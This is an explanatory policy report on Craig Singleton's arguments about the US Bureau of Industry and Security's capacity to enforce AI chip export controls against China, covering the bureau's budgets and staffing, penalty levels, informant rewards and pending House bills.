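# Craig Singleton on the Bureau of Industry and Security's enforcement capacity and funding

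## Craig Singleton, the bureau and the case for better enforcement

Craig Singleton directs the China Program at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute that works on national security and foreign policy. He is a former US diplomat who dealt with China, North Korea and the Indo-Pacific, and he now writes and testifies mostly on Chinese technology and its military uses. He has also argued, more briefly, that the United States restricts what China may buy without giving the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, or "the bureau") enough resources to enforce those restrictions.

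### What the bureau does

Export controls forbid sending certain goods, software or technology abroad, or require a licence to do so. The bureau writes these controls for goods with both civilian and military uses, decides on licence applications and investigates violations. It also keeps the Entity List of foreign organisations. Exporters need a licence to send controlled items to these organisations, and the bureau often refuses it. During the first Trump administration, this list was the main instrument against China's chip industry, and officials added particular firms to it, including Huawei, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. In 2023 and 2024 the Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips and on other technology for artificial intelligence (AI).

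The bureau's Office of Export Enforcement conducts its investigations. Some end in a settlement with the bureau alone. In February 2026, for instance, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that Applied Materials, a Californian maker of chipmaking equipment, would pay $252 million over illegal exports. The Justice Department must bring any criminal charges. In February 2023 the department and the bureau launched the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which, according to JD Supra's *Watching the Detectives*, also includes the FBI, Homeland Security and federal prosecutors' offices around the country.

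A composite example of how a server full of Nvidia chips reaches a Chinese data centre, based on common smuggling methods, shows where this system can catch a smuggler. An American manufacturer sells the server to a shell company in Southeast Asia, which has a name and a bank account but no use of its own for the machine. If the sale needs a licence, the bureau's licensing officers can ask who owns the buyer and refuse the licence. If it does not, the seller has to ask about the buyer's ownership, and a company founded last month will not be on the Entity List.

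A freight forwarder then ships the server and a bank handles the payment. Either may notice that the customer's orders far exceed its apparent business, and both have a reason to report it. *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, warns that the bureau and the Justice Department now pursue forwarders, financial institutions and data centre operators as well as exporters. If warned in time, officials can hold the shipment before it leaves. Once the server has reached the third country, an American official can still visit the declared address to check that the machine is there and running, but this requires local staff with the expertise to inspect it.

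The next leg, when the shell company sends the server on to China, is the hardest to see. American rules still apply to the server, but the bureau may never learn that it has moved. Matt Borman, a former senior bureau official, said in June 2025 that the bureau could use more information about controlled exports leaving third countries, as Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official* (2025) reported. After this leg, only investigation and punishment remain. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, think most enforcement now happens at this late stage. CNAS (2025) criticised the government for punishing violations afterwards when it could be looking for shell companies and transit routes it already knows about.

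### Singleton's statements

Singleton made his clearest statement on the bureau in testimony to a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee on 25 February 2025. In his written testimony, FDD's *Missed Milestones* (2025), he recommended that Congress "significantly increase funding" for enforcement agencies and gave the bureau as his example, but he did not name an amount. The money would pay for more monitoring, investigation and compliance work, so that the controls would have "real teeth" and well-funded Chinese firms could not simply bypass them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's official record, *Missed Milestones* (2025), lists the prepared statement as Singleton's. In his opening remarks that day, he called for "enhanced export controls" but did not mention the bureau.

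Singleton's reasoning for the request is a little loose, because he did not try to show how much American technology reached China through narrow rules and how much through weak enforcement. He blamed the Biden administration's "reactive, overly narrow focus" for letting the technology through hubs in Southeast Asia, and described Chinese firms using places such as Singapore as transit points. The two problems need different remedies, since more investigators cannot stop sales that the rules permit and broader rules do little without inspections. Singleton asked for both remedies, along with joint work by the Commerce, State, Treasury and Defense Departments to track rerouted goods.

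Eight days later he testified before the House Committee on Homeland Security. His written testimony, FDD's *Countering Threats Posed by the Chinese Communist Party to U.S. National Security* (2025), called in general terms for better export control enforcement but did not name the bureau. Its passage on goods that travel through third countries concerned Chinese products, not American chips bound for China. At the hearing he listed "sectoral export control bans" among the tools he wanted, according to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks. The committee's chairman, Mark Green, later sent him a written question about what should accompany tighter export controls. The published record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Countering Threats Posed by the Chinese Communist Party to U.S. National Security* (2025), contains no answer from him or from the two other witnesses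 who received questions.

In May 2025, Singleton and three colleagues published *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, named after the bureau's rule on AI chip exports and listed on FDD's *Chinese Communist Party* topic page. In October he testified to a Senate subcommittee about Taiwan. In that testimony, *Combatting PRC Illegal, Coercive, Aggressive, and Deceptive Behavior in the Indo-Pacific* (Singleton, 2025), he mentioned export controls only in passing, among American measures that had been "episodic and oftentimes reactive", and did not discuss the bureau.

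The fullest account of what is wrong with enforcement comes from a briefing call on 16 April 2026. FDD Action, the advocacy organisation affiliated with FDD, which endorses bills and briefs Congress, hosted Singleton together with Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute and a former State Department adviser. In the published summary, FDD Action's *Strengthening Export Controls* (2026), four weaknesses appear:

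- The bureau has too little technical capacity.
- Insiders who know of violations have too little incentive to report them.
- Civil penalties, the fines that the bureau can impose without a criminal conviction, often amount to a cost of doing business.
- Statutes of limitations, the deadlines for bringing a case, are too short for investigators to unwind a sophisticated smuggling network.

Each matters at a different stage of the server's route. Technical capacity matters while the bureau can still stop the server, either during licence review or at a foreign warehouse. Informants matter because a salesman or shipping clerk may know the truth about a buyer long before any official does. Sellers consider the size of the fine before the sale, and the deadline matters years later, when investigators are still tracing the sale through a series of shell companies.

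FDD Action credited the analysis to both briefers. The summary quotes Singleton by name four times, but he doesn't mention the bureau in any of those quotations. He presumably agrees with the list, which is in FDD Action's words and fits what he told the House in 2025. Enforcement was only one of three gaps that the two men described. The others were allied suppliers who sell what American firms may not, and Chinese laboratories that copy the abilities of American models without needing the chips. FDD Action ranked a bill on chipmaking machines as the first measure for Congress.

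Singleton's record on the bureau's enforcement therefore consists only of a two-sentence recommendation on funding and part of a list of four weaknesses. Others at FDD have also written on enforcement, and it is easy to confuse their views with his. Jack Burnham, an analyst in Singleton's programme, urged Congress in June 2026 to investigate how many chips Chinese firms had unlawfully obtained. Burnham (2026) expected renewed enforcement to close the gap only partly.

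### What smuggling proves

Singleton and Fedasiuk argued that the smuggling of advanced chips into China is a sign that the export controls are having an effect, because Chinese buyers would not need a black market if they could buy openly. They were responding to an obvious objection to more enforcement money, which is that the controls may not work if smugglers can get chips into China anyway, and that more money would be wasted on them.

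Smuggling is sound evidence of demand, since firms would not pay middlemen and risk losing shipments if Chinese chips already served just as well. But it doesn't show how many chips the controls keep out. If Chinese firms would buy *N* chips in an open market and smugglers bring in *S*, the controls withhold *N* − *S*. The existence of a smuggling network shows only that *S* is greater than zero, which is true whether *S* is a hundredth of *N* or nine-tenths of it. In the second case China would have nearly all the chips it wanted, at a higher price, and the briefers could still make the same argument. A drop in smuggling would also count in the controls' favour, so both good and bad news would support the argument.

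The answer therefore depends on the size of the trade. The briefers' main example was an indictment that the Justice Department unsealed on 19 March 2026. According to FDD Action's summary, prosecutors alleged a scheme to illegally supply Chinese buyers with over $2.5 billion worth of AI servers built around Nvidia chips. FDD Action put the price of a B200, a chip from Nvidia's advanced Blackwell generation, at about $35,000, so $2.5 billion would buy roughly 71,000 of them. The true number of chips could be lower, because part of a server's price goes on other components, or higher, if the servers held older and cheaper chips.

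The 71,000 chips in the case would be less than 2 percent of the roughly five million Blackwell units that Nvidia shipped in 2025, by the briefing's figures. They would equal about 9 percent, by count, of the roughly 800,000 units that Huawei shipped of its Ascend 910C, the main Chinese alternative. The most telling comparison is with Mythos, an Anthropic model then at the front of the field, which by the briefing's estimate used tens of thousands of chips and possibly as many as 100,000. On those numbers, one smuggling operation could equip a Chinese laboratory for work on a similar scale. FDD Action also cited a February 2026 Reuters report that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese laboratory, had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips. If so, smuggled chips have already been used to train the kind of model that the controls are meant to hold back.

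The evidence on the smuggling trade as a whole is thinner. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) concluded that smugglers were probably moving large volumes of AI chips into China, and that existing laws make detailed data hard to collect. Burnham's request for an investigation into the scale of the breach also suggests that this data is missing. Without a reliable total, nobody can say what share of Chinese demand the controls deny, so the briefers' stronger claim, that smuggling shows the policy is working, goes further than the evidence. The evidence does support a more modest version of their argument, that the chips are valuable to Chinese buyers, that at least one alleged operation was very large, and that catching more such operations would withhold more computing power from those buyers.

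Changes in the rules may eventually test the argument. If closed legal channels create the black market, opening some of them should shrink it. In 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume selling the H20, a weaker chip, in China. CNAS argued that this made enforcement more important, because a narrower set of rules has to hold more firmly. Looser controls would not necessarily reduce the bureau's work either, since licences come with conditions and, as Morrison Foerster pointed out, a growing licensed trade takes additional resources to monitor.

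### Friction and time

On the April call, Singleton said Congress should judge the controls by whether they create "strategic friction for Beijing and strategic time for the U ...", not by whether they are perfect. He had made a similar argument in February 2025, when he wrote that investment screening and export controls together could "throw sand in the gears" of China's weapons programmes and buy time for American and allied industry to innovate.

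It is a reasonable standard for a policy that will always leak, and there is evidence that the controls meet it. According to FDD Action, China's best manufacturing process is roughly a generation or more behind the leading edge (about 7 nanometres against 4), and Huawei's yield of usable chips from it is sometimes as low as 20 percent of the Taiwanese level. Borman, the former bureau official, also judged that the chip controls had slowed China's production of the most advanced chips. But most of this friction comes from restrictions on chipmaking equipment, so it is little evidence of how well the hunt for smuggled servers is going. Evidence of that would include the premium that Chinese buyers pay over the list price or the months they wait for delivery, but FDD Action's account of the call has no such figures.

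Singleton's standard also lacks a threshold. Almost any restriction causes some friction, so almost any would pass. To use the standard, Congress would need to know how much the controls delay China and how long they can keep doing so. Alan Estevez, who ran the bureau under President Biden, told The Wire China in the interview *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work* that there is "a time limit on how good these controls are going to be", because China will spend heavily to get around them. That is compatible with Singleton's view and strengthens the case for funding the bureau soon, because if the controls lose force over the years, an investigator hired now is worth more than one hired later.

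Critics of the controls go further, arguing that the controls themselves shorten the period by giving China a reason to build its own chip industry faster. Singleton and Fedasiuk answered that the drive for self-reliance under Xi Jinping, China's leader, began before nearly all of the American controls. That timing rules out the claim that the controls started the drive, but they may still have sped it up. By Singleton's own standard, any acceleration would have to be subtracted from the time gained.

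## Budget, staff and data tools

In February 2025, Singleton asked Congress for a significant increase in the bureau's enforcement funding. The bureau's budget for fiscal year 2025 was $191 million, about twice its 2013 budget. But more than half of the positions it had added since 2013 went to an office that does not work on export controls.

### Growth since 2013

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 403 funded positions at the bureau in fiscal 2013 and 585 in fiscal 2024. Annual funding grew by $97 million, or 104 percent, over the same period, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025). That implies a rise from about $93 million to $190 million. After inflation, the increase was 52 percent. Most of the new money came in 2022 and 2023, partly to enforce controls on Russia after it invaded Ukraine.

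Of the 182 added positions, 104 went to a new office that protects American information and communications technology from foreign adversaries. Its main project is a rule against Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars. Export enforcement grew by 44 percent, from 171 positions to 247. The bureau's licensing side had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024.

The bureau's workload also grew between 2013 and 2023. The number of licence applications it processed annually rose by 53 percent, to 37,943, and annual additions to the Entity List rose from 185 to 465. End-use checks, in which officials verify that a foreign buyer is genuine and uses the goods as declared, rose by 46 percent. Licensing staff fell furthest behind, from about 114 applications per position to 174, while enforcement staff grew about as fast as the number of checks. The number of checks is a limited measure of the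 need for enforcement, though, because the bureau chooses how many to carry out, and an agency with too few inspectors will carry out few checks however many suspicious buyers there are.

### Requests and appropriations

In June 2025 the Trump administration requested $303 million and 830 positions for the Bureau of Industry and Security in fiscal 2026, a 59 percent increase in funding, according to the bureau's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). The Senate Appropriations Committee proposed $211 million, as Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025) reported. Congress settled on $235 million, according to the committee's *FY26 CJS Conference Bill Summary*, so the bureau received about two-fifths of the increase it had requested.

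Enforcement fared better in the budget than the bureau as a whole. David Peters, the assistant secretary who runs export enforcement, told a House subcommittee in February 2026 that his unit had $87 million in fiscal 2025. The budget request would have raised that by 123 percent (Peters, 2026), to roughly $194 million. The unit got $122 million, according to *FY27 BIS Budget*, the July testimony of Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the bureau (Kessler, 2026). That was still a 40 percent increase in one year, and it took up most of the bureau's new money.

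For fiscal 2027 the administration asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions, with two-thirds of the money for enforcement.

| Fiscal year | Whole bureau | Enforcement | All positions | Enforcement positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | about $93m | – | 403 | 171 |
| 2024 | about $190m | – | 585 | 247 |
| 2025 | $191m | $87m | – | – |
| 2026, requested | $303m | about $194m | 830 | – |
| 2026, enacted | $235m | $122m | – | 299 |
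| 2027, requested | $450m | $301m | 1,077 | 669 |

*The amounts are not adjusted for inflation. A dash means that the sources cited here give no comparable figure.*

The House Appropriations Committee included the full $450 million in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*. It approved the bill in a party-line vote on 13 May 2026, but the parties were fighting over cuts to science and economic development agencies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Commerce-Justice-Science Bill Gets Committee Nod* (2026).

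The bureau does not have the money yet. Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that Congress had not finished its 2027 spending bills by 30 November and that a stopgap law was keeping agencies open until 11 December. Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Senate Appropriations Committee, expected another stopgap lasting until February or March. Such laws generally hold agencies at existing funding levels, so the bureau will spend the first months of fiscal 2027 at about the 2026 rate unless Congress makes an exception for it. That would leave much less time for a plan to more than double the enforcement staff within the year.

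### What the money would buy

Most of the proposed increase would pay for investigative staff. The largest item is $151.9 million for 290 new special agents and more export control officers abroad, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. Special agents, who have law enforcement powers, open cases, follow payments and shipping records, and work with prosecutors on criminal charges. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* reported that the request also includes 57 positions to generate leads and prosecute cases.

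New agents would not necessarily work on chip cases. The Bureau of Industry and Security enforces controls on hundreds of kinds of technology, and its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 lists convictions for sending firearms to Mexico, aircraft parts to Venezuela and a precision grinding machine to Russia. One defendant had filed false export papers for a ring that smuggled stolen cars. Unless the bureau reserves agents for chip cases, its effort against Chinese chip buyers will therefore grow by less than its enforcement budget.

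Export control officers work from American embassies and consulates and inspect buyers in person. They carried out about 88 percent of the 1,840 end-use checks that the bureau completed in 73 countries in fiscal 2025. Kessler put the number of enforcement officials overseas at 25, which works out to about 65 checks each per year. The 2027 request would raise the number to 65 officials, who could make about 4,200 checks a year at the same pace.

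The timing of those checks matters as much as their number. Only 54 of the 1,840 took place before the goods shipped. The bureau processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025, so it visited the buyer in advance for fewer than one application in 500. A check after delivery can still expose a shell company and stop its next order, but the first server may be gone by then. If the 40 extra officials divided their time as current officials do, almost all of the new checks would also come after shipment.

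Engineers decide whether a product falls under the controls. The chip rules depend on technical limits, so an agent who finds a suspicious shipment needs an engineer who can tell whether its chips exceed them and explain this to a jury. This expertise is the plainest meaning of the "technical capacity" that the April 2026 briefing found lacking. Yet the 2027 request includes only 38 such specialists, at $11.7 million, or about 5 percent of the increase. It would give $20 million to the bureau's programme of investigations that lead to tariffs.

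A new trading firm may seem harmless until an analyst finds that it shares a director or a warehouse with a company the bureau has already caught, or that it has ordered far more servers than its country's data centres can hold. Finding this by hand is slow. With good trade data and software, an analyst can search thousands of buyers and refer the most suspicious to an agent or to an officer at the nearest embassy.

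The bureau's present systems make even simpler searches difficult, and hiring more agents would not fix this. The bureau processes licence applications in an unclassified system, while the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, which also review them, use a classified one. The bureau keeps its background reports on foreign buyers on a third site, which few officials outside the bureau can open. Energy Department staff told GAO that they do not always know that a report on a buyer exists. Some reviewers have recommended refusing a licence simply to start the formal dispute process, which requires the bureau to share more information.

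### How many people are enough?

The officials in charge say they are short of staff. Peters told the House in February that "our resources are spread thin", even after the increase for 2026, and that the volume and complexity of violations had outgrown those resources. Kessler said in July that his enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle, and more than their counterparts at similar agencies had. Outside analysts had made the same complaint earlier. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared a staff of under 600 with the worldwide smuggling they were supposed to stop. In CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*, Allen cited press reports of at least eight networks smuggling AI chips to China, each with deals worth over $100 million.

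These claims are plausible, but they are not measurements. Kessler and Peters were asking for money, and neither gave the number of leads that agents had dropped for lack of time in their prepared testimony. Kessler also said that the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". Taken literally, that would mean at least 30,000 positions, compared with 669 in the budget request.

GAO found that the bureau had not done the planning needed to settle the question. Its last bureau-wide workforce plan, from 2016, estimated how long each task took and recommended hiring through 2022. The bureau stopped citing the plan in its budget requests after fiscal 2017, and officials could not tell GAO whether anyone had used it since, because the employees who had worked on it had left. The bureau now works out its needs one year at a time. Officials blamed "volatility in the fiscal environment",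 which is a fair explanation given the agency's repeated reliance on stopgap funding.

In March 2024 the bureau produced what it called a workload assessment, which identified a need for more enforcement staff and technical experts. GAO asked for the model behind the assessment but did not receive it. The bureau also gave no analysis to support the number of positions in its annual requests. GAO recommended a long-term workforce plan, and the Commerce Department agreed.

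The lack of an estimate of hours per investigation weakens the case for any particular staffing figure more than the case for growth. Without one, nobody outside the bureau can tell whether 669 enforcement positions are too many or too few, or why the right size for the whole bureau rose from 830 positions to 1,077 within a year. Singleton avoids the problem by asking vaguely for "significantly" more money, but Congress has to choose a number, and so far it has had to trust the administration's.

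Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has offered a different justification, telling House appropriators in April that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Peters's figures seem to support him, since enforcement cost $87 million in fiscal 2025 and brought in about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. But $95 million of that came from a single settlement with Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip design software, and the next hundred agents may not match the average return if they don't find another case that large. Fines would also eventually fall if the agents succeeded in deterring violations.

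### Three bills

The bureau's budget covers one year at a time, and several members of Congress want to write parts of its capacity into law. On 22 April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved three bills that would do this.

The BIS STRENGTH Act (H.R. 7003) would let the bureau hire semiconductor engineers, AI researchers and other experts outside the normal civil service rules and at competitive pay. It would also require an annual study of the skills the bureau lacks and struggles to recruit, according to Quiver Quantitative's *H.R. 7003*. The study would supply part of the planning that GAO found missing, though a list of skill gaps would not show how many people the whole bureau needs.

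The BIS IT Modernization Act (H.R. 4920) would replace the bureau's main computer systems with a single one for managing cases and analysing outside trade data. According to the bill tracker Congress Docket, the bill would also require commercial data sets and tools for tracing supply chains. These would help analysts find shell companies. The bill might do less for the other departments that review licences, because they use a classified system that belongs to the Defense Department. Bureau officials told GAO that adding information-sharing features to that system would be the Defense Department's job.

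The Export Controls Enforcement Act (H.R. 4505) would send more export control officers to American diplomatic posts, where they would inspect buyers and work with foreign governments. The bill overlaps with the 2027 budget request, but a legal requirement to send the officers would be harder to drop than a budget item.

The summary that FDD Action published of Singleton's April briefing with Fedasiuk names the STRENGTH Act among the measures that Congress should "fund and oversee", but not the other two bills. Five days later, the advocacy group endorsed all three in its *Action Alert* (2026), which quotes its government relations director, Connor Pfeiffer, but not Singleton. He may well support better software and more officers abroad, but those endorsements came from FDD Action.

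The committee approved the STRENGTH Act by 42 to 2, the IT bill by 39 to 5 and the bill on officers abroad by 41 to 3. It approved all 22 measures it considered that day, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026), but some votes were closer. A bill to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment passed by 36 to 8, and one to let other departments propose export rules passed by 25 to 19. Few members seem to object to a more capable bureau, but they disagree more about what it should forbid and who should decide. Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026) reported that the White House and industry were also likely to object to some of the day's bills and had already raised concerns about limits on chipmaking tools.

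The votes sent the three bills to the full House, and each would then have to pass the Senate. As of June 2026, Congress Docket's *H.R. 7003 BIS STRENGTH Act* (2026) still listed the committee vote as the latest action on the STRENGTH Act. Even if the bills passed, appropriators would have to fund any hiring, because the Foreign Affairs Committee can only authorise it.

### Slow hiring and reluctant leaders

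A larger budget does little good if the bureau cannot fill the jobs, but its vacancy rate does not suggest a hiring crisis. At the end of fiscal 2024, 52 of its 585 positions, or about 9 percent, were vacant. The bureau also expanded its staff slightly after Russia invaded Ukraine, using emergency money from Congress to create 57 temporary positions. It later moved 56 of them into permanent jobs that had been vacant. It also reported a "major ramp-up" in enforcement personnel in 2026.

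The 2027 request would add 370 enforcement positions in a year, almost five times as many as the bureau added between 2013 and 2024. New agents need training and supervision from experienced agents, who already have too many cases. The bureau would probably leave some of the money unspent in the first year or hire in a hurry. That is a good reason to spread the increase over several years, and to pass the STRENGTH Act first so that the bureau can compete for engineers. But it doesn't justify refusing the increase, because a bureau that hires slowly has to start early.

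The doubt about leadership is harder to resolve with more funding. Penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, while the bureau's overall funding barely changed. A few large cases account for much of the increase, and investigators may have started them years before. Even so, the increase shows that results can change greatly without any change in the bureau's size. One possible reason is that its leaders decided to pursue bigger cases, and leaders could also decide to stop pursuing them.

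Some failures begin with the rules or with management, and more agents would not have prevented them. Burnham, Singleton's colleague at FDD, called on the Commerce Department to write clearer and stronger rules and to start revoking Chinese firms' access to chips obtained unlawfully. In a smaller example described by GAO, the bureau removed conditions from five export licences without consulting the departments that had agreed to them. The bureau said the conditions were redundant or did not apply, but Defense Department officials learned of the change only when they looked up the old licences while reviewing new applications.

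Enforcement requires both money and leaders who are willing to act. Extra agents will do little good if leaders block their cases, and determined leaders will have little to bring to court if agents have no time to investigate. Congress could learn which problem is worse by asking the bureau how many credible leads agents set aside each year for lack of time and how many finished cases their superiors declined to pursue. A large number of neglected leads would support Singleton's request for funds, while a large number of declined cases would mean that Congress should look at the bureau's leadership before it pays for another 290 agents.

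## Penalties, informants and time limits

FDD Action's summary of the April 2026 briefing by Singleton and Fedasiuk criticized civil penalties on the grounds that a seller who expects an occasional fine can treat it as one more expense of a profitable trade. The summary also backed three bills that would raise the maximum fine, pay informants and give investigators more time to bring a case. In his 2025 testimony, Singleton asked for more enforcement money but not for higher fines.

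### The legal maximums

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which gives the bureau its powers, limits the civil penalty for each violation to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The bureau adjusts the dollar amount every year for inflation, according to Legilist, a site that summarises bills, and it had reached $374,474 by 2025. Criminal penalties, which require proof in court that the violation was wilful, go up to $1 million per violation and, for individuals, 20 years in prison.

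The ECRA Penalty Increase Act (H.R. 5853) would raise the maximum civil penalty to $1.2 million or four times the value of the transaction. The $1.2 million is slightly more than triple the current flat amount, which has already risen with inflation.

The flat amount matters for small sales. Anyone who illegally exports a single B200 chip, which costs about $35,000, already risks a fine of more than ten times its price. For anything worth more than about $187,000, such as a server with eight of those chips, the multiple sets the limit.

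### A worked example

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a dealer ships $10 million worth of servers to a forbidden buyer and makes a profit of $2 million. If *p* is the chance that the bureau catches the dealer and *F* is the fine, the fine deters someone who cares only about money when

*p* × *F* > $2 million.

At today's maximum fine of $20 million, the break-even chance is 10 percent. At $40 million, the maximum under H.R. 5853, it is 5 percent. The break-even chance depends on the profit margin but not on the size of the shipment, because profit and fine both grow with the shipment. For a dealer who made $5 million on the same shipment, which is conceivable when chips are scarce, it would be 25 percent under the present law and 12.5 percent under the bill.

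Those figures assume the maximum fine, but the bureau can settle for much less. In June 2026 the German manufacturer Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for selling about $72 million worth of sensors and software to Huawei without a licence, according to BIS's *News and Updates*. The fine was half the value of the goods and a quarter of the maximum. At that rate the dealer would be fined $5 million, and the break-even chance would be 40 percent. Bosch had reported itself and cooperated, so a smuggler could expect a harsher penalty, but the case shows that raising the maximum changes little unless the bureau also seeks larger fines.

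The example leaves out punishments that may frighten a dealer more than a fine. Officials can seize the goods, the Bureau of Industry and Security can take away the right to export, and a court can send the dealer to prison. In fiscal 2025 the bureau reported 232 seizures and 29 orders denying export rights to people or companies with criminal convictions. Its investigations also led to prison sentences totalling 2,668 months, though some of the longest were not for export offences. One defendant received 192 months in a cocaine and money laundering case.

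Deterrence through fines also assumes that sellers weigh the risk of a fine against the profit, but some don't know that they are breaking the law. Coastal PVA Technology, a California company that sold brushes used in chipmaking to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, had no formal export compliance policy. Kharon reported that a senior executive told the bureau the company had been unaware of the ban. A large fine may still persuade other firms to learn the rules.

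The chance of getting caught matters most. If the bureau catches only one dealer in a hundred, the expected cost of a $20 million fine is $200,000, and doubling the fine raises it to $400,000, still well below a $2 million profit. The fine would have to reach $200 million, or twenty times the value of the goods, before the dealer broke even. Nobody knows how often chip smuggling is detected, but if the rate is that low, Congress would gain more from investigators and informants than from a higher maximum fine.

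### The large settlements

Penalties from the bureau's cases rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The bureau itself imposed $108 million of the 2025 total as civil penalties, and the other $216 million came from criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution.

Cadence Design Systems accounts for much of this. In July 2025 it agreed to pay the bureau $95 million and reached a separate agreement with the Justice Department that included $45 million in forfeitures. Cadence admitted that employees of its Chinese subsidiary had knowingly passed American technology to organisations that develop supercomputers for China's military.

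The bureau completed 53 civil cases in fiscal 2025, with penalties totaling $108 million. The 52 cases other than Cadence totaled about $13 million, an average of $250,000 each. The bureau also sent 455 warning letters, more than eight for every civil case, though some of those violations may have been trivial. A $250,000 penalty can hurt a small exporter, but a large chip company would hardly notice it, so the briefers' complaint fits ordinary cases better than one would expect from the annual total.

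The Applied Materials case is the best test of whether the legal limit on penalties is too low. After the bureau put SMIC on the Entity List in 2020, Applied Materials kept sending it ion implanters, machines that embed charged atoms in silicon wafers. The company built them partly in the United States, finished them in South Korea and argued that this made them foreign products. The bureau counted 56 illegal shipments or attempts between November 2020 and July 2022, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement With Applied Materials* (2026). The goods were worth about $126 million, and the penalty was about $252 million, the maximum of twice their value.

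The limit therefore did constrain the fine, and under H.R. 5853 the bureau could have asked for up to $504 million. Kharon, citing the settlement, reported that Applied Materials had feared that waiting for a licence would endanger $1 billion a year in business. Because the law ties the limit to the value of the illegal shipments, a company that breaks the rules to keep a valuable customer may risk a fine much smaller than the business it is protecting. Setting the limit at a higher multiple of the shipments' value would narrow that gap.

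Applied Materials accepted the maximum fine, although companies that settle usually hope for a discount. The agreement included a three-year export ban, which the bureau suspended on condition that the company pays and complies. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission also closed their investigations without action. Applied Materials sells most of its machines abroad, so avoiding a ban may have been worth more to it than a smaller fine.

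Kessler considers the problem largely solved. He told the House in July 2026 that too many businesses used to treat the controls as an ordinary expense and carry on as before, but that this had changed dramatically under President Trump. He meant the controls in general, not only fines. His evidence was the rise in penalties, which shows that the bureau became tougher but not that companies changed their conduct.

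The comparison with 2024 also makes the bureau look stronger than it is, because that was a weak year. The bureau imposed its largest stand-alone penalty, $300 million against the disk drive maker Seagate, in 2023, under President Biden. Kessler added that civil penalties in 2026 had already reached double the 2025 amount, but the Applied Materials settlement alone was enough to double them.

Even so, some executives have probably taken notice. Fisher-Owens, a lawyer quoted by Kharon, took the Applied Materials penalty as a sign that the bureau thinks big companies ignore small fines. The company's lawyers and managers also had a more personal reason to be careful, since the compliance staff and senior executives responsible for the shipments no longer work there.

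### Smugglers abroad

Cadence, Applied Materials and Bosch have export businesses they want to keep and assets that American officials can reach. A shell company in Southeast Asia has neither. Its owners can close it when the bureau's letter arrives and open another under a new name. If they never intend to pay a fine of twice the shipment's value, they have little reason to fear one of four times the value.

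Large settlements can still hurt smugglers indirectly, because every shell company needs a supplier. A manufacturer that has seen a competitor pay $252 million has a reason to ask who owns a new customer and why it needs so many servers. If enough suppliers did this, smugglers would have to pay more or wait longer for chips. A jump in black-market prices after a big settlement would be good evidence of this effect, but Kessler offered no such evidence in his testimony.

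This indirect pressure fails when someone at the supplier is part of the scheme, as prosecutors allege in the $2.5 billion server case. The defendants in that case include a co-founder of the manufacturer Super Micro. Such a person has more to fear from prison than from a fine on the company. Indictments in the bureau's cases, which covered all kinds of goods, rose from 112 in 2024 to 162 in 2025. When organisers stay in countries that will not extradite them, the United States has to rely mainly on seizing shipments and cutting off their suppliers.

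### Paying informants

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act (H.R. 6322) would reward people whose information leads to a fine of more than $1 million. Its House sponsor, Thomas Kean, set out the terms in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Kean, 2026), which he submitted for the annual defence bill. Informants would share 10 to 30 percent of what the government collects, or $2 million to $6 million on the $20 million fine in the example. H.R. 5853 could double that reward.

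Foreigners would qualify for payment, which matters because much of the smuggling takes place outside the United States. Informants could report anonymously through a lawyer, though they might have to identify themselves to be paid. An employee who lost a job for reporting could sue for reinstatement and double back pay, but this would help employees in the United States far more than those in countries such as Malaysia or China.

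Layers of shell companies hide a smuggler from investigators, but each layer also needs people to sign papers, move money and handle shipments. Suppose ten people know about a sale and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 percent, which is also the break-even chance in the example. If rewards raised each person's chance to 3 percent, the combined chance would be about 26 percent. This illustration assumes that people decide independently and that every report ends in a maximum fine, but it shows why a modest effect on each insider could matter more than doubling the penalty.

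However, the rewards depend on fines that the government collects, and a bankrupt shell company pays none. Kean's text also mentions information that leads to forfeitures, but its award formula covers only fines. An informant would therefore earn the most by reporting a manufacturer, bank or distributor with money in the United States, and might earn nothing for exposing the small trading firms further down the chain.

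Kean's text also limits awards for compliance staff and internal auditors, who may know most. They could generally claim only if they had reported the problem within the company and waited at least 120 days, unless they reasonably believed that the company was obstructing an investigation or that serious financial harm was likely. The delay gives honest companies time to correct mistakes, but a smuggling network could move many servers in four months.

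More tips would also mean more work for the bureau. Officials would have 60 days to decide whether a tip was credible, and they would have to open a formal investigation if it was. That would be difficult for agents who already have more leads than they can handle.

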